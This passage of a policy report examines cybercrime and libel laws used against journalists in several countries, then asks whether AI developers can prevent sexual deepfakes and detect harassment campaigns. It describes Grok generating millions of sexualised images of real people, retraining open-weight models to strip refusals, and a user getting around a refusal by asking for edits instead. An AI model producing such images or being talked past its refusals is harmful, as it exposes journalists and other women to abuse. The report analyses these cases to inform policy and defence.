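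The new wording has a flaw, however. According to CPJ's *Precious Eze Chukwunonso*, section 24 covers knowingly false messages sent with the aim of causing disorder, endangering someone's life or, in the Act's words, "causing such messages to be sent". Read literally, the last aim is circular, because anyone who sends a message intends it to be sent. A court should reject that reading, since it would make the other two aims pointless, but the police can arrest someone before a court has considered the question.

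In September 2024, prosecutors charged Chukwunonso and three other journalists under the amended section. The four had implicated the head of Guaranty Trust Bank in an alleged fraud worth one trillion naira ($600 million). Prosecutors would have to prove that the journalists knew the story was false and published it for one of the listed purposes. A story about a banker seems unlikely to have been meant to cause a breakdown of law and order. The case also shows that a powerful private person can benefit from such a law as easily as a minister can.

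Another reporter, Daniel Ojukwu, had written about alleged misuse of public money by an office in the presidency. In May 2024, about two months after the amendment, police detained him for more than a week and accused him of breaking the Cybercrimes Act.

*SERAP asks ECOWAS Court to repeal Section 24 of Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act* (Nairametrics, 2025) reports that SERAP has returned to the court to have the amended section repealed or changed again. Under the section, the sender of a message still faces prison or a fine of up to seven million naira. The amendment has improved defendants' chances at trial, but it has done little for reporters whom the police detain before investigating.

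### Kenya's amendments and the court challenge

In October 2025, President William Ruto signed Kenya's Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes (Amendment) Act, which extended a 2018 offence of cyber harassment. The original section 27 made it a crime to send a message that the sender ought to know "detrimentally affects" someone, or one that is "grossly offensive" and affects the person. The 2025 Act added messages likely to cause someone to commit suicide. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison, a fine of 20 million shillings (about $155,000), or both.

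The older wording of Section 27 is more dangerous to journalists than the suicide clause, which at least describes a grave harm. The older wording covers communication that detrimentally affects a person, and an accurate story about a bribe does that to the official who took it. The section has no exception for true statements or for reporting in the public interest.

The amendments also allow a national cybercrime committee to have internet providers block a website or app that promotes unlawful activities, terrorism, extremism or sexual material involving minors. This must be "proved", but the provision does not require that a judge see the proof. The committee consists largely of senior officials, including the heads of the police and the intelligence service. "Unlawful activities" could include a protest that the police have banned.

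A week after Ruto signed the Act, High Court judge Lawrence Mugambi suspended the "detrimentally affects" and "grossly offensive" parts of section 27, including the new words on suicide. His order was to last while the court considered a challenge by the Kenya Human Rights Commission and Reuben Kigame, a gospel singer who had tried to run for president. It did not cover the power to block websites.

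Kenyan police could arrest people for what they wrote even without the amendments. In June 2025 they detained Albert Ojwang, a teacher and blogger, after the deputy police chief, Eliud Lagat, complained about posts on X. They suspected Ojwang of false publication, another offence in the 2018 Act. Officers drove him from western Kenya to Nairobi, where he died in custody within two days. The police first said that he had hit his head against a cell wall, but a post-mortem pointed to assault. Prosecutors later charged several people with murder, including police officers, but not Lagat.

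Ojwang's death is an extreme case, and changing the cybercrime law would not prevent murder. But a law that lets a senior officer have his own subordinates arrest a critic puts the critic in the custody of people with a reason to harm him. If the arrest had required a court's permission, Ojwang might never have been detained.

### Cyber libel in the Philippines

Libel was already a crime in the Philippines, and the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 raised the maximum prison sentence from a little over four years to eight if the libel is online.

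In May 2012, four months before the president signed the Act, the news site Rappler published an article that cited an intelligence report linking the businessman Wilfredo Keng to crimes. Rappler corrected a spelling mistake in the article in February 2014, and Keng complained in 2017. Investigators at first thought his complaint was too late but changed their minds, and prosecutors treated the corrected article as a new publication covered by the Act.

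In June 2020, a Manila court convicted Maria Ressa, Rappler's head, and Reynaldo Santos over an article Santos wrote. It sentenced each to at least six months and up to six years in prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2022 and raised the maximum to six years, eight months and 20 days. Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, remained free on bail and appealed to the Supreme Court, where the case was still pending in 2025.

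State prosecutors chose to pursue Keng's complaint, although the article was five years old. Philippine law made their task easier because it presumes that a defamatory statement is malicious, even if true, unless the accused shows good intentions and a justifiable motive. Keng is a private citizen, and his complaint does not prove that President Rodrigo Duterte, whose drug war Rappler had investigated, ordered the prosecution.

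In another case in 2023, the Supreme Court held that a complainant has one year from discovering a cyber libel to file a complaint, not the twelve or more years that lower courts had allowed. The ruling could help Ressa if Keng had known of the article for more than a year when he complained.

In 2014, the same court struck down a more dangerous part of the Act, a clause that let the justice department block online material without a judge's approval. It also protected people who merely react to a libellous post, but it left the libel offence in place for the original author, so Ressa could still be prosecuted.

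### Milei's complaint against Mengolini

A president can take a reporter to court without a cybercrime law. In July 2025, within weeks of the start of the deepfake campaign against Julia Mengolini, Javier Milei filed a criminal complaint over what she had said about him and his sister on television more than two years earlier. The offence, *injurias*, is an attack on a person's honour and long predates the internet. It is a private offence, which the complainant has to pursue without a public prosecutor, according to LatAm Journalism Review's *Courts block Milei’s efforts to prosecute journalists over critical coverage*.

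| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 3 May 2023 | Mengolini makes the remarks about Milei, then a presidential candidate |
| July 2025 | Milei files the complaint |
| Later in 2025 | A court dismisses it |
| 18 December 2025 | A court reopens it |
| 12 February 2026 | Free-speech experts submit a brief to the federal cassation court, which reviews lower courts' rulings |
| 8 November 2026 | A newspaper reports that the courts have revived the complaint |

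Two rulings went against Mengolini, and they are easy to confuse. PEN International dates the first and reports that the court thought her remarks were not fully in the public interest. Página 12's *La Justicia revivió una denuncia de Milei contra Mengolini por “injurias”* (2026) reported the second. Since the case was before the cassation court in February, the November report most likely means that this court upheld the reopening. Either way, the complaint was still open in November 2026, and neither ruling is a conviction.

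It matters whether Mengolini's remarks concerned the public interest because Argentina excluded statements on such matters from the offence in 2009, after losing a case at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The February brief, *Amicus Curiae en el proceso CFP 002644/2025/1 Incidente Nº 1* (Palacios Ramírez, Zara and colleagues, 2026), quotes the remarks. Besides joking about Milei and his sister, Mengolini recalled his comment that she would be first lady if he won, and then mentioned the taboo on incest.

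Milei can reasonably argue that a hint of incest concerns his private life. But his sister's likely role in a future government was a fair subject during a campaign, and he did give her one of the most powerful posts in it. Palacios Ramírez and colleagues argue that candidates must tolerate even shocking criticism. They also cite an Inter-American ruling against Chile, in which the court reasoned that a criminal case intimidates a speaker even if it ends in acquittal. This argument against criminal cases seems stronger than any defence of the joke. A judge could find the remarks cruel and still think that a president who wants to answer them in court should use civil law.

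The 2009 reform also abolished prison for the offence and capped the fine at 20,000 pesos, now worth less than $20 because of inflation. Defending the case for more than a year costs far more than the fine.

Milei has lost similar cases. *La Corte Suprema rechazó un recurso de Milei y cerró la demanda* (Cappiello, 2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 the Supreme Court ended his suit against Carlos Pagni, whom he accused of comparing him to Hitler. Two weeks later, the cassation court refused to let him take his complaint against Ari Lijalad to the Supreme Court and ordered him to pay costs. Lijalad had linked Milei's speech to that of the Nazis. According to Perfil's *Milei perdió otra vez en la Justicia contra el periodista Ari Lijalad* (2026), every court had already rejected that complaint, but Milei could still petition the Supreme Court directly. Both journalists' columns were plainly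 about politics, which may explain why judges dismissed these cases more readily than the one against Mengolini.

### The case for these laws

Governments have real problems to solve. Rehmat and Khattak acknowledge that doctored pictures and recycled footage spread widely during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. False reports of an attack can start a panic or lead to revenge. In Nigeria, an official notice published by allAfrica justifies the 2024 Act as necessary to protect critical infrastructure, counter terrorism and strengthen national security. Supporters of Kenya's amendments wanted to protect children and victims of cyberbullying.

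Victims of online abuse also need criminal law. *Cyberstalking in Nigeria* (Nwafor, 2024) describes victims who develop depression, lose their jobs or kill themselves. Nigeria's section 24 covers pornographic messages, so police could use it against someone who shares a fake nude of a reporter. Kenya's section 27 lets a victim ask a court to order the accused to stop.

Azma Bukhari, the information minister of Pakistan's Punjab province, turned to cybercrime laws in 2024 after a sexual deepfake of her spread online. She complained to federal cybercrime investigators and petitioned the Lahore High Court. She was a victim regardless of her position in government, though it may have helped her get the authorities' attention.

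Her case supports the intimate-image offence, but not the false-information offence in section 26A, which did not yet exist. Section 26A would not have helped her much anyway, since a fake nude of one woman is unlikely to cause fear or unrest among the general public. Most of the security aims in the Nigerian notice do not depend on section 24, because other parts of the Act deal with hacking and attacks on infrastructure.

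Offences meant to protect individuals can also be used against people who allege abuse. In 2020, Pakistani investigators opened a PECA case against the singer Meesha Shafi and eight other people. Another singer, Ali Zafar, had complained that they defamed him online after Shafi accused him of sexual harassment, which he denies. A woman who publicly accuses someone of harassment may therefore be investigated by the same agency she would ask for help with a deepfake.

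The Council of Europe's *Cybercrime policies/strategies* is a useful assessment of PECA because the organisation promotes cybercrime laws. It finds that PECA covers most of the offences in the Budapest Convention, the main European treaty on the subject, but that several of its investigative powers lack conditions and safeguards. Pakistan could add those safeguards and still outlaw hacking, fraud and sexual fakes.

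### A clause-by-clause test

Seven questions help show whether a law is likely to protect or endanger reporters. The table applies these questions to section 26A and to article 16 (on intimate images) of the UN Convention against Cybercrime. The UN General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, and states began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect ninety days after the fortieth ratification, and then binds only states that have joined.

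| Question | A safe answer | PECA, section 26A | UN convention, article 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What conduct is a crime? | A specific act | Spreading any "false or fake" information | Sharing a sexual image of an adult without consent |
| What must the accused have intended? | To do the act, knowing the facts that make it wrong | To publish; "reason to believe" that the information is false is enough | To share the image "without right"; states may also require intent to harm |
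| What harm must there be? | Serious harm to a person, or a violation that is harmful in itself | A likely "sense" of fear or unrest; nobody need be hurt | None beyond the violation of privacy |
| Who may complain? | The victim, or an independent prosecutor | Almost anyone, including public bodies | Left to national law |
| Who orders removal? | A judge, or a platform subject to quick appeal | A body that the government largely appoints | Left to national law |
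| What is the penalty? | In proportion, with no arrest for speech unless a judge approves | Up to three years; arrest without a warrant | Left to national law, but sanctions must be proportionate |
| Is there a public-interest defence? | Yes, in the text | No | Not expressly, though "without right" leaves room for one |

Section 26A fails on all seven. Article 16 does much better on the first three, because a prosecutor could not apply it to a news story about corruption, even one that annoyed people. But a careless or hostile government could still combine this narrow offence with pretrial detention, and nothing in Article 16 would prevent that. Other articles require respect for human rights in general terms.

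Article 16 also leaves a serious gap in protection against synthetic harassment. It defines an intimate image as a "visual recording" that was "private at the time of the recording", but a deepfake of a reporter doesn't record a private moment. The definition covers recordings "made by any means", so a court might stretch it to include deepfakes, but the natural reading excludes most sexual fakes. The treaty sets a minimum, and states can go further, as the American, European and British laws on intimate images do. Pakistan's section 21 does too, since it expressly covers placing a face on a sexual image.

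The public-interest question matters when a recording is genuine. In the hypothetical case of the minister and the lobbyist, the reporter who published the leaked video shared an intimate image without consent. A national law that copied article 16 word for word would leave a judge to decide whether the phrase "without right" protects her. An express defence would be safer, and it could still require her to blur the images if the story did not depend on showing them.

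Nigeria improved its cybercrime law's provisions on intent and harm, but police still detained journalists because the amendment did not change who could complain or when officers could make an arrest. A country that can change only a few clauses would probably protect reporters more by requiring a judge's approval for arrests and content removals than by refining its definition of falsehood. Judges would have to read the article before approving a request, though they may still approve bad ones.

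A law's maximum penalty can also affect reporters who have left the country. Under the UN convention, states are to help one another collect electronic evidence of "serious crime", which means any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Section 26A falls below that threshold, but Philippine cyber libel and Kenya's harassment offence are above it. A government that had joined the convention could therefore ask another member for the account records of an exiled reporter it accused of either offence. The other state could refuse, for example if the conduct is not a crime under its own law or if it believes the request is really meant to punish the reporter for her political opinions.

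## Can AI developers stop the fakes from being made?

AI developers can stop some fakes, mainly those that people try to make with hosted models. A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can refuse a request for a fake nude of a reporter. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they can run and alter it without the developer's knowledge, so the developer can't refuse their requests.

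### What the rules forbid

A misuse policy is a developer's rules on what people may not do with its models, and the filters and account bans that enforce them. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) all ban intimate images made without consent. So does SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, whose rules now carry the SpaceXSI name. The four policies differ more on insults, politics and jokes.

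| Developer | Sexual images of real people | Harassment | Impersonation | Political use | Satire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Bans non-consensual intimate content | Bans threats, intimidation, harassment and defamation | Bans it, along with using a likeness without consent in ways that could pass for real | Bans campaigning, lobbying and election interference | No stated exception |
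| Anthropic | Bans intimate fakes, tools for making them, and all sexually explicit content | Bans humiliating or bullying people, and coordinating harassment | Bans it if it misleads people | Bans false political information, fake accounts and hidden sponsorship | Exempts clearly disclosed parody and satire from a ban on impersonation |
| Google | Bans non-consensual intimate images and pornography | Bans harassment, bullying and insults | Bans undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes meant to deceive | May make exceptions for art or public benefit |
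| SpaceXSI | Bans undressing real people or showing them in an intimate or sexual context | Bans stalking, doxing and defamatory portrayals | Bans it if deceptive | No specific rule | No stated exception |

Google's ban on insults and Anthropic's ban on humiliating people would both cover a picture of a reporter as a pig. They would also cover a picture of a president as a pig, which is an ordinary subject for a cartoonist. Anthropic makes an exception for satire in its rules on impersonation, but not in its rule on humiliation. None of the four policies gives users more freedom to mock a minister than to mock a reporter, so a company that allows political humour also allows some degrading pictures of journalists.

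The AI-generated video of Julia Mengolini kissing her brother contained no nudity, but xAI's current wording, "intimate or sexual context", probably covers it. OpenAI's rules on harassment and on realistic likenesses should cover it too.

Anthropic's ban on hiding who sponsors political messages comes closest to covering a campaign by accounts close to a government. It would apply to the Kenyan hashtag team if a government contact supplied the team's messages, as one member told Amnesty International. It would not apply to a sincere supporter who posts under his own name, although the rules on harassment still would.

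Governments can sometimes negotiate different terms. Anthropic may adjust its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers if it considers the remaining safeguards adequate, and OpenAI may approve exceptions for particular partners. Neither company suggests it would let a government harass reporters.

### What happens to a request

A developer has several chances to stop users of its hosted model from turning a reporter's portrait into a nude, starting with the choice of training data. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* explains that the company removes child abuse material from its training data so that its models don't learn to produce it. A developer can leave out adult nudity for the same reason. A model trained on few images of naked bodies will draw them badly, though it may also become worse at anatomy in general.

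When a request arrives, a filter can check both the text and the uploaded photograph. It needs both because a request to add a swimsuit is harmless for a photo of a shop mannequin but abusive for one of a reporter at her desk. The model may also refuse, since developers train models on examples of requests to decline. If it produces an image anyway, another filter can examine the image before the user sees it, which catches nudity that the request didn't explicitly mention.

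Nudity filters don't detect whether the person in a picture is real or has consented. A developer can compare uploaded faces with those of well-known people, but that protects presidents better than local reporters. It can also require users to state that they have the person's consent. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that OpenAI did this for users who uploaded pictures of other people to Sora 2, its video generator. A harasser can lie about consent, but the company then has a clear reason to ban him.

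Filters also block harmless requests. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model receives a million image requests a day and 1,000 of them are attempts to undress someone. A filter that catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others will stop 950 abusive requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so about nine in ten of the requests it blocks are harmless. A company that loosens the filter to please the customers it wrongly blocked will let more fakes through.

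Some enforcement comes after a fake has been made. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page. People can also report to Google that someone has used their likeness in its Gemini app without consent, but they have to use a different process to request the picture's removal. A journalist would also need some reason to think that Gemini had made the picture.

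Companies publish little evidence of how well any of this works against harassment. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, but that figure covers every kind of violation (Anthropic, 2026).

### The Grok case

xAI had a rule against sexual fakes before Grok began producing them in large numbers. An earlier version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and the sexualisation of children. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported on 2 January that Grok had apparently broken the rule on children.

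Grok has a public account on X, which xAI owns. Users could ask it to alter a photograph that someone else had posted, for example by removing a woman's clothes or putting her in a bikini. The account then published the result, so users could make and publish a fake in a single step. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) describes a sample in which 95 per cent of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to other people. A woman could therefore find the fake directly beneath her own photograph.

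The risk was not new. Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK* reports that xAI released an image and video tool with a "spicy" mode for adult content in July 2025. A comment from the University of Oxford notes that victims had raised concerns before the case became widely known.

On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then, up from 311,762 in the nine days before (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

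The most widely quoted estimate, of three million sexualised images in 11 days, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. The CCDH used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images. The tool marked 12,995 of them, or 65 per cent, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The same share of 4.6 million is about three million.

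With a sample this large, chance could shift the estimated total by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children, 23,000 images, is less precise because it is based on 101 pictures. Allowing for chance alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition of "sexualised" matters much more than the sampling. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the CCDH counted as sexualised any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. The CCDH did not look at what users had asked for, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of people who do not exist, and it did not know who had consented. The three million figure is therefore not a count of non-consensual fakes, let alone of fake nudes.

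Two other analyses also found that a large share of the images were sexual or showed people wearing very little.

| Who counted | Images examined | What they looked for | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCDH | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
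| AI Forensics | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53%, with no estimate of a total |

None of the three published a figure for journalists. AI Forensics found that 6 per cent of its sample showed public figures, more than 350 people in all, and that a third of them were politicians. One of the CCDH's examples was an image of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini with white fluid on her head.

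### What xAI changed

On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), X limited Grok's image tool to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but paying users could still use the tool to undress people in pictures. On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for subscribers, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) describes a narrower block that applied only where such images are illegal.

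Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then ignored most requests for bikini images but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Engadget reports that pictures stayed available at their own web addresses after X took down the posts.

ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, first recorded an explicit ban on "undressing or nudifying real persons" in xAI's policy in July 2026. This ban is clearer than the old one on pornographic likenesses, which a user could have claimed did not cover a bikini. But a clearer rule does not ensure that Grok's filters work. Reuters found that Grok generated sexualised images even when users stated that the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media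 watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). That article appeared in October but does not date the tests, so they may predate the new clause.

The case is evidence that a developer can reduce abuse within days when it chooses to, and that a written policy does little if the developer doesn't enforce it in the product. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites reports of internal documents showing that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She argues that the developer chose to leave out the missing safeguards.

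### What regulators did

Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began inquiries within weeks. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened its case against X on 12 January. Three weeks later it determined that it had no jurisdiction over xAI, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert (2026). MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* (2026) reports that British law limits Ofcom's power to investigate images that people create with a standalone chatbot. Ofcom can therefore examine how X handled the spread of the fakes, but not everything that people made in Grok's own app.

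In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and how X handles reports and complaints about it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists no finding against X so far. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can also ask a court to make payment firms and advertisers withdraw from the platform. In September Ofcom (2026) separately warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against illegal intimate images.

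The European Union's inquiry began on 26 January and was still open in early December. Its main question, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service. Vergnolle points out that X had produced three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok. She doubts that new rules, such as the EU's ban on undressing tools, are a better answer than vigorously enforcing the existing ones.

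### Open-weight models and nudification apps

Regulators could at least write to xAI, but when someone runs an open-weight model at home, no one else can block their requests. The user decides which filters to run and can retrain the model to remove much of its developer's refusal training. The developer can't see this happen or recall the copies. Meta's rules for Llama 4, a family of open-weight text models from 2025, ban harassment and unauthorised impersonation, but Meta can't see the insults people generate with their own copies.

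Choosing the training data is the most lasting control a developer has over an open-weight model. Stability AI, a British company, filtered explicit pictures out of the data for Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator it released in 2022. But people who wanted to make sexual images could keep using the previous version.

If a general image model can't draw a particular person, users can teach it to with a small add-on file. In 2025 researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found nearly 35,000 downloadable models for making fakes of identifiable people, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times in total. About 96 per cent of the people depicted were women.

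The operator of a nudification app runs a model, often an open-weight one, and sells the pictures, so customers don't have to do the technical work themselves. The operator could refuse requests as easily as OpenAI can, but it makes its money by fulfilling them.

### Shops, payments and model-sharing sites

Such a business still needs customers to find it and pay, so other companies have some power over it. Apple's and Google's app stores forbid apps that digitally undress people and have removed several, Engadget reports. They left Grok available in January 2026, although 28 women's groups and other organisations had asked them to act. A chatbot with many lawful uses is harder to ban than an app that only undresses people. But the stores have also been inconsistent about the simpler apps. That same month, the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found dozens of them in both stores.

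People also find these tools through advertising. Meta sued the company behind an app called CrushAI in June 2025 over advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Marsh, of the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, writes in *Sexualized images on X* that sexual AI images on X are a problem well beyond Grok. Marsh quotes a post offering readers a look at their neighbours without clothes, and writes that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into the problem.

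Payment companies have had some success in pressuring model-sharing sites. Civitai, one of the largest, banned models of real people in May 2025 under this pressure. The ban made the models harder to find, but copies people had already downloaded still worked.

Payments can also help to identify offenders, because a subscriber's card is better evidence of who he is than an account name he can abandon. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* criticises X for turning harm into a "paid-for capability", but says the same paywall might help to track abusers.

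### How many fakes can refusals prevent?

Three quantities determine how much refusals achieve:

Fakes prevented = share made on hosted models × share refused × share of refused users who do not switch tools

Suppose people attempt half of all fakes on hosted models, developers refuse 90 per cent of those attempts, and 30 per cent of the refused users give up. Refusals would then prevent 13.5 per cent of all fakes (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.135). These numbers and the variations below are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

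| Situation | Made on hosted models | Refused | Do not switch | Prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting example | 50% | 90% | 30% | 13.5% |
| Developers refuse every attempt | 50% | 100% | 30% | 15% |
| Twice as many users give up | 50% | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Half of the hosted use moves elsewhere | 25% | 90% | 30% | 6.75% |

In this example, perfect filters would raise the share of fakes prevented by only 1.5 percentage points. Making other tools harder to find and pay for would prevent far more, so app stores and payment firms may matter as much as further improvements to a filter that already works well. But if hosted models refused only 10 per cent of attempts, they would prevent 1.5 per cent of the fakes, and better filters would be the obvious place to start.

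The Grok case is weak evidence about the last factor. Undressing tools existed long before December 2025, but the output of Grok's account rose fourteenfold after Musk publicised a tool that worked inside X. Many of its users had apparently not bothered to look for another tool. Such people may give up when a model refuses their requests. However, some of the extra pictures were harmless, and some users probably moved to Grok's app after January.

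People in a campaign against a reporter are likely to be more persistent than people trying out a fashionable tool. Only one of them also needs to succeed, because the rest can repost the fake. If three supporters each try to make one, and each has a 13.5 per cent chance of being stopped, the chance that all three fail is about 0.25 per cent (0.135 × 0.135 × 0.135). Refusals can therefore greatly reduce casual abuse while doing little to protect a reporter whom a determined group has targeted.

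### Do labels reduce the harm?

Developers can also mark the images, video and audio their models produce. A visible watermark is a logo or a line of text. An invisible one is a faint pattern in the pixels or sound that software can detect. A provenance label is a record attached to the file that states which tool made it. Under C2PA, a standard that many technology companies have adopted, the record carries a digital signature so others can check whether anyone has changed it. Digital Watch reports that OpenAI used all three kinds of mark on Sora videos.

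A provenance label helps viewers only if the platform reads it and displays a notice, and platforms often strip labels from uploaded files. The makers of nudification apps have little reason to add labels at all. A missing label is therefore no evidence that a picture is real.

Even a label that everyone sees may do little to reduce the harm of a sexual fake. In a study published in 2021, the legal scholars Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace asked more than a thousand Americans how wrong it was to post various deepfakes. Participants judged non-sexual fakes less harshly if a label identified them as fictional, but the label made no such difference for pornographic ones.

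A degrading story may also influence people who have been warned that it is fake. In experiments published in 2026 by the psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, even though they had been warned it was fake.

Both studies measured onlookers' reactions, and neither tested whether a label helps the person depicted. A label would probably not have helped Cathy Newman much, since she already knew the video of her was fake.

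Marks may be more useful for tracing where a fake came from. Many Sora videos carried the creator's name in a moving watermark, and OpenAI kept internal search tools that could trace a video back to Sora. A reporter who found such a fake of herself would at least know which company to ask about the account that made it.

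## Can AI developers detect the campaigns behind the fakes?

AI developers can detect some campaigns, because the people who run them also use chatbots to plan attacks, write comments and draft reports for their bosses. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of operations against journalists and other critics, and sometimes name the company or state body they think was responsible. But almost all their evidence concerns text, and no developer in the cases below caught someone making a sexual deepfake of a reporter.

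### What a developer can see

A social media company usually discovers a campaign after the posts have appeared. The developer of a hosted model can detect it earlier, from the user's requests, any files they uploaded and the model's answers.

Users often reveal who or where they are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Iranian propagandists who hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, then named their institutions and job titles in their chats. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes accounts that claimed to belong to a Hong Kong consultancy but were mostly active during business hours in mainland China and wrote in the simplified characters used there.

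A single request rarely reveals a campaign, since a marketing firm might also ask for 50 short posts about electricity prices. Anthropic found a user in Kenya who repeatedly asked for exactly 50 tweets and wanted them to look spontaneous. The user applied the same template to praise a minister, attack the opposition and advertise shops.

Investigators also look for accounts that share a network connection, software or instructions. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, all for a program he had named "fake_news_3.py". Paying customers leave billing details as well, though the companies seldom mention these in their case studies.

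Developers can then search the internet for sentences the model wrote. An exact match shows that a post came from a particular user's chats, but not who commissioned it. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't observe an operation directly once it goes live, and that it relies on public sources and other companies' data after that.

Developers also can't see what a user does with other tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) notes that operators increasingly use several companies' models. One account in the network with the Hong Kong cover story asked ChatGPT how to install FaceFusion, a program that can swap faces in live video, and the model answered using the program's public instructions. The network had also looked up presenters at the broadcaster Voice of America. There is no evidence that anyone made a deepfake of a presenter, but OpenAI would not have seen one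 made with FaceFusion on a user's own computer.

### Operations against journalists and critics

The table covers six operations. The first comes from the June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), and the fourth from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). Both companies measure reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for posts that stay within one community on one platform, to Category Six.

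| Operation | What users asked for | What the model refused | Reach | How the company describes those responsible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Sneer Review" (OpenAI, June 2025) | Comments on a video that falsely accused the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch of appearing in a pornographic film | Nothing reported | 25,000 likes on the network's two TikTok videos, possibly many of them fake | "Likely China-origin"; one user claimed to work for the propaganda department |
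| "Cyber special operations" (OpenAI, February 2026) | A plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and editing of reports on attacks on dissidents | The plan, but not the editing | Few or no views for most posts OpenAI found | "An individual associated with Chinese law enforcement" |
| "Trolling Stone" (OpenAI, February 2026) | Comments attacking Rolling Stone Argentina over its article on an alleged cult leader | Nothing reported | Low Category Four, because regional news sites ran some of the network's articles | Partly a "for-hire actor" in Pakistan; no client named |
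| "Data Center Bandwagon" (OpenAI, June 2026) | Insults aimed at the Chinese dissident Li Ying, known as Teacher Li | Inflammatory or personal attacks on him | Category One | Likely staff of a private firm working for Chinese provincial governments |
| Campaign against Uyghur journalists (Anthropic, September 2026) | A plan to report their accounts in bulk, discredit them and use bots against them | Covert interrogation and large-scale fake personas | Not given | A contractor for Chinese state security, with "low confidence" |
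| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood (Anthropic, September 2026) | Personal files on prominent journalists and members of the European Parliament | Nothing reported | Category Three | Linked to United Arab Emirates officials, with "high confidence" |

The attack on Baloch, who has criticised Chinese investment in her region, most resembles the sexual harassment of women reporters. OpenAI does not say how the video was made, but the network used ChatGPT to write shocked comments about it. OpenAI counted 220 generated comments, while TikTok displayed 199 under the video, so most of the apparent commenters were probably invented. A viewer who doubted the video might have taken the comments as a sign that others believed it.

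The man linked to Chinese police left the fullest record, because he used ChatGPT to polish his unit's progress reports. The reports described posting a fake obituary and gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian, and provoking another dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filing thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI confirmed that X had restricted Hui's account and that many accounts imitated him. It could not confirm that the complaints caused the restriction, because only X has the relevant records.

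Progress reports are also unreliable, since the people who write them want to impress their superiors. But this one included an admission of failure. Of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 (under 0.3 per cent) had received over 300 shares or comments.

Harassment that reaches few people can still do serious harm. The Breakout Scale was designed for propaganda, which needs a large audience, but harassment may need to reach only the target and her family. The same unit claimed to have sent one critic terrorist images by private message, which would score nothing for reach however much they frightened him.

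Refusals didn't always stop the work. ChatGPT refused to plan the attack on Takaichi in mid-October 2025, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to edit a report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag online, attached to memes that its models had apparently not made. The account was still open two weeks after the refusal, which helped OpenAI learn what the police were doing but also let the police use ChatGPT to edit their work. OpenAI does not say whether it left the account open on purpose.

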